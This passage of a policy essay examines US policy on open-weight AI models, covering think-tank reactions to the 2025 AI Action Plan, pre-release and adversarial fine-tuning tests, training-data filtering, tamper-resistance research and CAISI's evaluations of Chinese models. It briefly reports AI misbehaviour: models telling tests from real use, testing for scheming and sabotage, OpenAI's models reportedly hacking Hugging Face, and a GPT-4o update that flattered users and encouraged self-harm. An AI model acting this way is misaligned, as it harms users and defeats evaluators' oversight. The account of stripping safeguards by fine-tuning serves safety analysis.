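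As with a restriction on release, how much this matters depends on whether the American model is better than what China already has. By June 2026, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable systems with open weights. A middling American open model would have given those developers little.

Keeping weights secret doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer can send a closed model enough questions to train another model on its answers, a practice called "distillation". In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. According to Uren, both Lambert and Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, doubted that distillation explained how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was. If they were right, Chinese developers needed American models less than IST's argument implies.

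IST's two arguments also conflict. The United States needs China's help to prevent proliferation to terrorists, since Chinese companies publish strong models too, but treating China as the danger means keeping the technology from it. The nuclear history that Hatz reviewed is discouraging on this point. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in the 1940s, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The nonproliferation treaty came later, once both superpowers saw limits as in their own interest.

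The usual reply is that American open models serve national security by displacing Chinese ones, an argument several policy groups had made before the plan. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that users go elsewhere whenever the United States makes its models harder to get or less reliable, and cites GLM 5.2 as an example. In October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* called Chinese laboratories "the global default for open-weight AI".

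The reply is a sound argument against a broad restriction, but IST had not asked for one. IST was worried about models powerful enough to need containment, and winning customers from Kimi would not make up for giving everyone a dangerous capability. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, made a version of the argument that better addresses IST's concern. He wanted the government to make *safer* open-weight models a national priority, and warned that it would otherwise leave the field to China. His proposal depends on whether developers can make safeguards that keep working once users have the weights.

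### Whether the discussion took place

IST asked for an "honest assessment" of the risks and "a serious and coordinated national security discussion on the limits of openness", which it offered to help lead. It did not ask for a ban, a licence or a capability threshold.

A public argument about open weights followed, though it took about a year to become prominent. By the summer of 2026, companies, think tanks and cabinet members were all taking part. But the government's part in it was not very coordinated, and was not mainly about the limits IST had in mind.

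In May 2026, the White House was circulating a draft executive order with provisions on open-weight models, according to a Politico report described in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026). Within 48 hours, the White House floated a system for vetting frontier models before release and then backed away from it. Trump's order in June set up voluntary testing, but officials at first left out open models. MacCarthy attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. In the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *Rapid Reaction* to the order, one expert called it "a missed opportunity to catalyze policy leadership" on frontier models. IST had made much the same complaint about the AI Action Plan's treatment of AGI.

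Officials showed more urgency in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions on Chinese AI companies would be "on the table", citing the theft of American technology through distillation. Just Security observed that the administration did not object to open models as long as American companies supplied them. The dispute over Chinese intellectual-property theft does not address IST's question of whether some models are too dangerous for anyone, including Americans, to publish.

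In September, Hedlin wrote that what the government should do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". That is a fair description of federal policy, though hard to accept for the public debate, given the summer's headlines. As late as November, Meyers and two co-authors were asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

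Intelligence agencies may have assessed the risks in secret. Reuters reported that the Chinese government asked its own companies whether to stop publishing their best models, which is the clearest public example of a government doing so.

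## Groups that praised federal evaluation and did not mention open weights

IST's mostly favourable statement included one critical paragraph on open weights. Several other groups that work on the risks of advanced AI published favourable reactions in the same week but did not mention open weights. Their other publications give little reason to read this omission as consent or as tact towards the White House.

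### Relief at the plan's safety measures

Many people who worry about AI had expected a much worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the 25 July issue of a weekly AI newsletter, described expectations as "rock bottom". Its writer had expected the plan not to pay even lip service to the risks, and found almost everyone they spoke to that week pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the plan "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that warns the public about advanced AI, was "pretty happy" with a lot of it.

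Transformer listed the parts of the plan that drew the most praise: research into interpretability and control, CAISI's role in testing, location checks on exported chips, DNA screening, and the absence of a full moratorium on state AI laws. It also listed shortcomings, chiefly that companies still didn't have to evaluate their models. Neither list included the section on open models.

### What IAPS, LawAI and ARI wrote

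*IAPS Researchers React*, the longest reaction, collects two dozen signed comments from eleven people at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The research non-profit reviewed the plan for its effects on national security. Shaun Ee thought it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI only for someone to steal or sabotage the result. Ee and Joe O'Brien counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier, and asked Congress to fund it properly. Oliver Guest welcomed the instruction to monitor foreign AI projects because DeepSeek's progress had surprised many policymakers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but Guest discussed it only as a foreign developer.

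The IAPS staff also had criticisms. Onni Aarne objected to letting Chinese companies build on American chips, after the administration reversed its position on Nvidia's H20. Cara Labrador opposed withholding money from states that regulate AI where there are no federal rules. Oscar Delaney wanted more transparency from American developers. O'Brien discussed the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, one of the five actions in the White House's section on open models, but he wanted it to support security and reliability research.

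The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published its reaction on the day the plan came out. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put federal evaluation of national-security risks first. Two more items were about testing and standards, and others covered the theft of model weights, chip exports, incident response and fake evidence in court. The tenth item was the plan's treatment of state laws, which Bullock liked because it did not go as far as the moratorium the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1.

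In a four-sentence statement that Iyer reproduced, Carson praised the plan's measures on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response as a chance to understand "the big risks frontier models create for the public". But he called the plan's targeting of state safeguards "cause for concern".

The format of these responses partly explains why they did not mention open weights. Bullock listed only highlights, so his list shows at most that the endorsement of open weights was not among the ten things he liked best. Carson wrote only four sentences. The IAPS response was much longer and included a proposal for a reserve corps of AI experts with security clearances. CNAS had published signed comments in a similar format, and two of its analysts discussed open models.

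### What the groups had asked for in March

The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*, so it could not have answered the White House's request in March. IAPS, ARI and METR all sent long submissions. METR is a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, often before release.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions open-source developers once, as people who need government research on subjects like evaluation and model security. The mention is friendly but doesn't address what anyone should publish. The institute also wanted a federal centre to evaluate frontier models, security standards for model weights equivalent to the top two levels of the RAND framework, and continued funding for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The White House put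 NAIRR in the Action Plan's section on open models, and none of the eleven commenters remarked on it.

IAPS wrote that models due later in 2025 would probably be able to guide novices through known biological and chemical attacks, and it estimated that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were only about six months behind the American leaders. Because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, the two estimates imply that a downloadable model could give similar help at some point in 2026, though IAPS did not draw that conclusion.

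Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) made 26 recommendations. None were about open weights, though two would have affected open models. ARI wanted federal contractors that develop state-of-the-art models to demonstrate robust safeguards against the creation of bioweapons and other weapons of mass destruction. An open model's ability to pass would depend on whether testers first tried to remove its safeguards, which ARI did not specify. As with IFP's prizes, a developer that failed could still publish the model.

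ARI's other relevant proposal was that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power to run models, not only those who rent it to train them. ARI was concerned about hacking, scams and radicalization, which depend on running thousands of copies of a model at once. Such checks could catch someone running a downloaded model on rented machines, which the model's developer cannot monitor. They would do much less to prevent virus design, which, as ARI pointed out, does not require so many copies.

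ARI also asked for a federal evaluation of DeepSeek R1, but the purpose was to measure America's lead. ARI and IAPS both wanted the government to keep Biden's AI Diffusion Framework with adjustments, and neither commented on its exemption for open-weight models. MIRI, which did have a view on open weights, raised the subject when it commented on the same framework.

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) comes closest to taking a position on open weights. METR argued that developers should secure their weights first, because theft could take away their choice of whether to make the weights "openly available", share them with trusted partners, use them only in-house, or hold them back. METR thus treated open release as one legitimate option among several.

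But METR also asked the government to prepare to require, if needed, that models above a capability threshold have security strong enough to withstand at least criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Like FLI's export licences, this would in practice forbid open release of the most dangerous models, but METR did not say so.

It did describe how to find such a threshold. In a "human uplift" experiment, researchers measure how well people carry out important steps of a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The people without the model can still use ordinary research tools such as search engines, so the experiment measures something close to one part of NTIA's marginal risk. METR thought it inappropriate to demand safeguards for every system, since many are plainly not dangerous.

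Together, these passages would fit a policy like the Institute for Progress's, which would allow open release only below a threshold. But METR did not propose such a policy, and its short summary of the submission, *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, does not mention open release.

### ARI's silence once open weights became a live dispute

ARI's 2026 publications are a better test than its July 2025 statement, because open weights had by then become a prominent policy question. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In early August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the administration's decision to leave such models out of its voluntary testing framework.

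ARI also criticized the framework that same week, but its objection was that the administration had not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported ARI's complaint that the rules cannot work if nobody outside the technology companies has seen them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also published its own proposal for federal law that month, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum safety standards and check that these developers met them. The proposal drew no distinction between open and closed models, so an American company that published a frontier model's weights would face the same rules as one that sold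 access to the model.

The emergency powers ARI proposed suggest it was mostly thinking of closed models. Senior officials could halt a release or recall "a deployed model from service". An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Halting a release would work as well for an open model as for a closed one, but a recall would not, and ARI did not address the difference.

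Two other ARI documents from 2026 also do not address open weights. In a May letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested that AI companies should need a "greenlight for release" from federal evaluators to qualify for government contracts. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for testing before any frontier model reaches the public, with safeguards if the tests find dangerous capabilities. Both proposals would put pressure on companies that want to publish weights, but ARI never said whether it intended this.

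### Why the groups may have said nothing

Any explanation of why Carson did not mention open models is an inference, and such omissions were common. Only two of the 16 statements in Iyer's collection mention open models, one from CDT and one from CCIA, a technology trade group. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute praised the plan without mentioning them, even though his institute opposes making American models harder to get and its website carried an article noting that the plan addresses open models "at length". A group with a firm view can leave it out of a short statement, so Carson's silence is almost no evidence of ARI's view.

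**The measures were weak.** The plan's section on open models mostly left developers to do what they were already free to do, so groups may have seen nothing in it worth praising or opposing. CAIS made a similar judgment in writing. This could well explain the groups' silence in July 2025, but it does not explain ARI's silence in August 2026, when the administration's exemption had a practical effect and ARI published a legislative proposal without mentioning the exemption.

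**Other issues were more urgent.** This explanation has the most evidence. The fight over state AI laws was only weeks old, and the administration had just changed its position on selling chips to China. Four of the two dozen IAPS comments were about chips. In October 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) (2025) announced a memo to the administration against selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. ARI's *In the News* lists two joint efforts with the Alliance for Secure AI in the summer of 2026. One was a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers against federal preemption of their laws, and the other asked Trump to investigate OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face. A small advocacy group can work on only a few issues, and ARI chose these. The explanation works less well for IAPS, which addressed many less urgent subjects.

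Staff disagreement may explain why these groups did not mention open weights, since people who worry about AI do disagree about them. But the IAPS comments were individually signed, so two colleagues could have taken opposite sides. Disagreement is more likely to silence a group that takes positions as an organization, such as ARI, and none of ARI's documents shows any sign of it.

**The groups wanted to keep their access to the administration.** The White House was interested in who approved of the plan, and its *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from supporters as varied as Amazon and American Beverage, a soft-drink trade group. In a May 2026 letter, ARI offered to help Trump as a "constructive partner".

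Concern about losing access to the administration does not by itself explain why these groups didn't mention open weights, because they criticized the administration on subjects it cared about at least as much. Carson attacked its approach to state laws, and the IAPS staff attacked its chip sales. Before the plan existed, MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, quoted ARI's executive director warning that a "hands off approach" would repeat the mistakes of social media policy. Another group, the Institute for Security and Technology, welcomed the plan and questioned open weights in the same statement.

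Another possibility is that some of these groups focused on dangerous capabilities and large developers, and regarded the release of weights as a detail. METR's thresholds depend on what a model can do, and ARI's depend on computing power and money. Someone who thinks in those terms may assume that a good rule for frontier models will also cover open ones. Together with competing priorities, this seems the most likely explanation for ARI's silence, which would make the gap in its recall power an oversight.

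### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The simplest test would be for a reporter to ask the groups why they didn't mention open weights, though they would have little reason to admit to protecting their access. Drafts would be more reliable evidence. If an early version of Carson's statement or the IAPS comments had a passage on open weights that somebody later cut, that would suggest disagreement or caution. If no draft mentioned the subject, Carson and IAPS were probably thinking about other things.

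If a group raised open weights with Congress or state legislators but never with the White House, that would suggest it was protecting its access to the White House. ARI mentioned open weights in neither its letter to Trump nor its August proposal for legislation, which counts against that explanation.

If the groups did not mention open weights because the 2025 measures were weak, they should have spoken up once federal policy on open models began to matter. ARI did not do so in its August proposal. For IAPS, LawAI and the Alliance, the natural place to check is their reactions to the framework's exemption.

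Disagreement among staff should be visible in what they publish under their own names. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), there is at least a hint of a shared leaning against publishing the weights of the strongest cyber models. The institute's *Scaling Securely* appears alongside a report on "differential access", a strategy of using access to AI to give cybersecurity defenders an advantage over attackers. Publishing those weights fits badly with that strategy, since attackers could download the models as soon as defenders could.

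## What evaluation and monitoring can do once weights are public

Several groups praised the plan's evaluation measures without considering how those measures would apply to a model that anyone can download. The Institute for Progress (IFP) and others who accepted open release below a danger threshold also relied on evaluation, because someone has to test whether a model falls below the threshold. Whether these positions are reasonable depends partly on how much testers can learn before the weights are public and how much anyone can do afterwards.

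In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) took a general framework for managing AI risk and marked each step that assumes the developer still controls the model. Some of them work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and the others at Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in the paper's conclusions.

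### Testing before release

In ordinary testing, evaluators ask a model for help with dangerous tasks, or give it tools and a practice target, and record how far it gets. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. Company staff tested Inkling's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organizations had early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out weapons and hacking abilities, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

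MIRI argued in 2024 that such tests cannot prove a model safe. Tse and colleagues likewise treat the results as a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, and add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The developer of a closed model can test it with its filters and refusals in place, because that is what customers get. Users of an open-weight model can remove both, so the same test reveals little about the capabilities a determined user will have. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, testing only the safeguarded version will understate the danger by more as models grow.

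### Testing a deliberately dangerous version

The obvious remedy is to remove the safeguards before testing. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the developer trains a private copy of its model to comply with harmful requests, or to be as good as possible at harmful tasks, and then evaluates the copy. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

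Thinking Machines ran a milder test. It trained copies of Inkling to stop refusing and repeated its weapons and hacking evaluations. The copies gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. This is decent evidence about what Inkling could already do without its refusals, but weaker evidence about what abilities someone could add by training it on specialist material.

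*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organization, and found that only OpenAI reported an adversarial fine-tuning test. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, though only in a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing it afterwards. Developers may do safety work that they don't report, but outsiders can't rely on it.

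Even when developers do run the test, it has limits. Fine-tuning is one of many ways to modify a model, and Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can hold against some of them and fail against others. There are too many combinations for anyone to test them all.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both looked at marginal risk, as NTIA had, which means comparing a new model with existing ones. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when every release looks acceptable on its own. A fixed limit would prevent this, though a developer that respected one might have to hold back a model while its competitors published similar ones.

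### The release decision

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They say a developer can publish the weights of a green model, whose risks remain acceptable even after malicious modification. The developer should release a yellow model only in stages or to selected users, and suspend the release of a red one.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. Controls on access can make a moderately dangerous closed model acceptable, but they end once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They do not quantify the difference. If they are right, IFP's threshold for open release should be well below the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to offer as a service.

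Their framework leaves out the risk of AI escaping human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. MIRI, which worried about careless people using published models, would disagree.

In August 2026, Z.ai decided to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals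 Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models and have no plan to drop the requirement. Two weeks may be enough to test a model and repair some important software, but it is probably too short for the many organizations that install repairs slowly. Z.ai also set the length of the delay at the start, which suggests it expected the tests to improve its safeguards more than to change its decision to publish.

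### Tracking published copies

The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report notes that modifications to a model may be hard to monitor unless someone uploads the result. Tracking them therefore mostly means watching the sites where people share models, such as Hugging Face.

Researchers can infer which published model a variant descends from by comparing their weights. Developers can also put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies later copies. Neither tool works well at scale yet. According to Casper and colleagues, charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and the methods work poorly on variants made by merging several models. Watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after routine changes, such as compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware.

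Özcan and colleagues point out that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model variants whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Researchers can count these because the makers published them, but a terrorist group with a private variant has no reason to upload it.

Publicly shared variants of a model are still worth monitoring, because many people who would misuse a model can't modify it themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They worry most about how these groups interact, since a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and share the result with ordinary users. A hosting site that finds and removes these variants makes misuse harder for the least skilled people, but it does little to stop the professional team.

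Developers can also look for indirect signs of misuse. If criminals are abusing a closed model in some new way, others are probably trying the same thing with open models of similar ability. Companies and governments can share warnings and incident reports. Tse and colleagues concede that these methods don't close the gap in visibility. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but, given that gap, was right not to treat this as evidence of safety.

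### A model that becomes dangerous six months later

Suppose a developer will not publish any model that can complete half of a set of realistic hacking tasks. Its new model completes 30% of them as built and 40% after testers fine-tune it to be as dangerous as they can make it, so it passes. Six months later, researchers publish a better training method, and copies of the model trained that way complete 55%.

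If the model is closed, the developer can repeat its test with the new method and choose a response. It can block that kind of training on its service, add a filter, or limit help with hacking to security firms it has checked. It can also search its records for customers who have already used the method. If nothing else works, it can withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Any of these responses may fail, since filters miss things and someone may have stolen the weights, but the developer can keep trying.

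The developer of an open model can repeat the same test and learn the same thing, perhaps sooner, because outside researchers can run it too. But the developer's responses are much weaker. It can stop offering the download, ask hosting sites to remove copies, warn the companies whose software is at risk, and publish a safer successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that ending downloads can still slow a model's spread and that a good replacement can make the old version obsolete. That is plausible for ordinary users, who want the best model available. But people who want the hacking ability will keep their copies, and the developer can't identify them.

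This is MIRI's point about irreversibility, and something close to it has happened. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight release. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, further training alone more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. This suggests that a model can still have a lot of room to improve after its developer has tested and published it. It is not evidence that any criminal could have made the same improvement, because few others have the necessary skill and computing power.

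That improvement indicates roughly how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs. To stay under the 50% limit after a doubling, the model in the example would have needed to score below 25% in its worst-case test. A developer that applied this margin would have kept the model closed, along with many others that never became dangerous.

### The UK institute's review of measures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its review of measures for open-weight models in August 2025. The review covered safeguards built into the models, tools released alongside them, and procedures for developers.

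| Measure | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Keep the model from learning much about a harmful topic | Filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Suppress harmful abilities after training | Users can quickly undo current methods |
| Model provenance | Identify copies and trace variants | People can evade it with some effort, and hosting sites have to adopt it |
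| Data provenance | Mark AI-generated content so that researchers can study its spread | Users can remove the marks |
| Filters and monitoring tools | Prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse | Users can switch them off |
| Full-access audits | Estimate worst-case harm, including after modification | They measure the risk without reducing it |
| Documentation | Help outsiders study the model | It does not restrain users |
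| Staged release | Let the developer watch how people use the model at each stage | Control ends with the full release |
| Identity checks | Show who is using the model and allow selective access | They stop working once anyone can download it |
| Pulling and replacing a model | Slow its spread | Existing copies remain |
| Withholding the weights | Avoid many later risks | Users lose the benefits of openness |

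Researchers on the institute's safeguards team rated these techniques and described the ratings as their best guesses. They considered data curation, which can reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits, which can measure that risk before the developer decides whether to release the model, two of the most important. They thought that no current measure offers a hard guarantee, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

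Both of their preferred measures take effect before release. Measures that take effect afterwards mostly help with accidents, careless users and research. The timing of federal tests under the plan therefore matters a great deal. A test after release can inform defenders and the developers of later models, but it comes too late to affect whether the weights go online.

### Filtering dangerous training data

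Data curation relies on the idea that users can't easily recover knowledge a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the text for one model unfiltered, and for others they first removed documents about biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine.

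Their filter had two steps. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training set. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

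O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter by asking the models multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Many were easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without reading them, and ran a second version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

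The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid the added safeguards, but not the effects of filtering. This matters for businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and might otherwise remove a safeguard without noticing.

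These results are impressive, but three things limit what they show about real releases. The questions test factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that. The longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a well-funded group could afford much more fine-tuning. The filtered models could also still answer questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers noted, however, that someone who can already find the right document may gain little from the model.

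Results elsewhere are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on its open model. They suspect that the details of the method matter a lot, and developers publish too few of them to compare results properly. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language.

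Nobody knows whether filtering will work in much larger models, which might be able to infer what the filter removed. Thinking Machines acknowledged this possibility but thought filtering was promising for biology, where much of the important knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model can't infer.

### Safeguards added after training

Most of the other research is on making finished models harder to tamper with. In one approach, called "unlearning", developers train a model to lose a particular ability. In another, they train the safeguards against simulated attacks so that removing them takes more work.

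The inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but independent testers get much worse results. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods had held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that assessment. The more durable methods also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Before relying on such a safeguard, a developer should at least have somebody else try to break it.

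Even a much better result would be hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps can be quick and cheap, so a safeguard might outperform all earlier ones in laboratory tests but barely hinder a real attacker. Obtaining suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, but they considered this uncertain too.

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), makes a related objection in its title, that confirming information is gone from a model does not show that the model resists tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence. Tse and colleagues mention a newer approach in which developers train certain abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that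 part out of the release. Researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

For now, a developer should assume that a capable user can remove any safeguards it adds after training. Its remaining options are filtering the training data, which is promising in some fields, and choosing who gets the weights.

### The tiers proposed by the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, made a proposal about that decision a week after the White House published its plan. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. They described four kinds of access:

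- **Open release.** Anyone can download the weights. The authors expected this to remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified access.** Researchers with credentials can download a model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already check their users in this way.
- **Sandboxed access.** People can experiment with the model in a controlled environment but never receive the weights.
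- **No release.** The developer keeps any model that it cannot release safely.

Verified access is the riskiest of these arrangements because one careless or dishonest user can make the weights public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Sandboxed access avoids this risk but rules out some of the research that people want open weights for.

The authors wanted government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Security agencies could contribute classified information. Developers would test their own models against these standards and run the access schemes. The authors wanted the standards to be enforceable, but they did not say which body could overrule a developer that judged its own model too generously. In their later article, Özcan and colleagues expected the rules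 to develop from voluntary efforts into binding law.

*Beyond the Binary* also considers developers in other countries. It compares Anthropic, which had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous for weapons development, with DeepSeek, whose open-weight R1 scored higher on some general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that these benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help develop weapons, but the comparison shows how little one company's caution achieves if another publishes a similar model. The paper recommends that the international network of safety institutes agree on common standards. It considers formal certification through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization preferable in principle but too slow.

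This would help with countries that want to cooperate. The authors conceded that even the existing institutes had different priorities and that the American one's future was uncertain. They proposed no way to deal with a developer or government that declined to take part. The framework that Z.ai helped write is a modest reason for optimism because its zones resemble these tiers and a Chinese developer adopted them without a treaty, although Z.ai itself assessed the model it published.

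### Outside scrutiny and defensive uses

Supporters of open models reply that publishing weights also reduces some risks. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of safeguards comes from open models. Thinking Machines points out that researchers could discover how shallow a model's refusals are only because they could study its weights directly. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered models so that others could test them.

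Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used one to investigate the attack on its systems. The winning team in a US government competition on AI and cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. Attackers are experimenting too, and in the same week Axios reported that researchers had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

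Much of this work does not require anyone to publish the strongest models. Z.ai could have found and reported the same flaws while keeping its weights private. Thinking Machines proposes that before the public can download a model, defenders get early access, vetted defenders can fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. The argument for publication is stronger for defenders whom such schemes would miss, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Closed models refused to help even Hugging Face, which is a well-known company.

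The balance can also change over time. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold partly by how well a society can withstand misuse, so a model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable the next, after companies have repaired their software. This is a reason to delay a release without ruling it out forever. Whoever decides then has to judge the world's defences as well as the model, and nobody has a good test for those defences.

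The best approach probably differs between biology and cybersecurity. Filtering looks most promising for biology, where defenders take longest to benefit from an open model. It looks least promising for cybersecurity, because much of the knowledge needed to repair a program is also needed to attack it, but defensive use is most valuable there. A developer could reasonably filter out advanced virology and still publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, if defenders had used it for long enough beforehand.

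## Whether federal testing came to cover open-weight models

By late 2026 the federal government was testing open-weight models, but its published evaluations were of Chinese models, and most came out after the weights had been released. It had set up a different system for American developers, who could voluntarily submit models before release. According to press accounts, that system leaves out open-weight models, though officials have said this could change.

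### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. In September 2025, two months after the White House told it to study Chinese AI, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

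CAISI later published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, together with the UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K3.

| Model | When CAISI published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind four American models on nearly all of 19 benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025, 36 days after release | 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, against 65.6% for GPT-5 |
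| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
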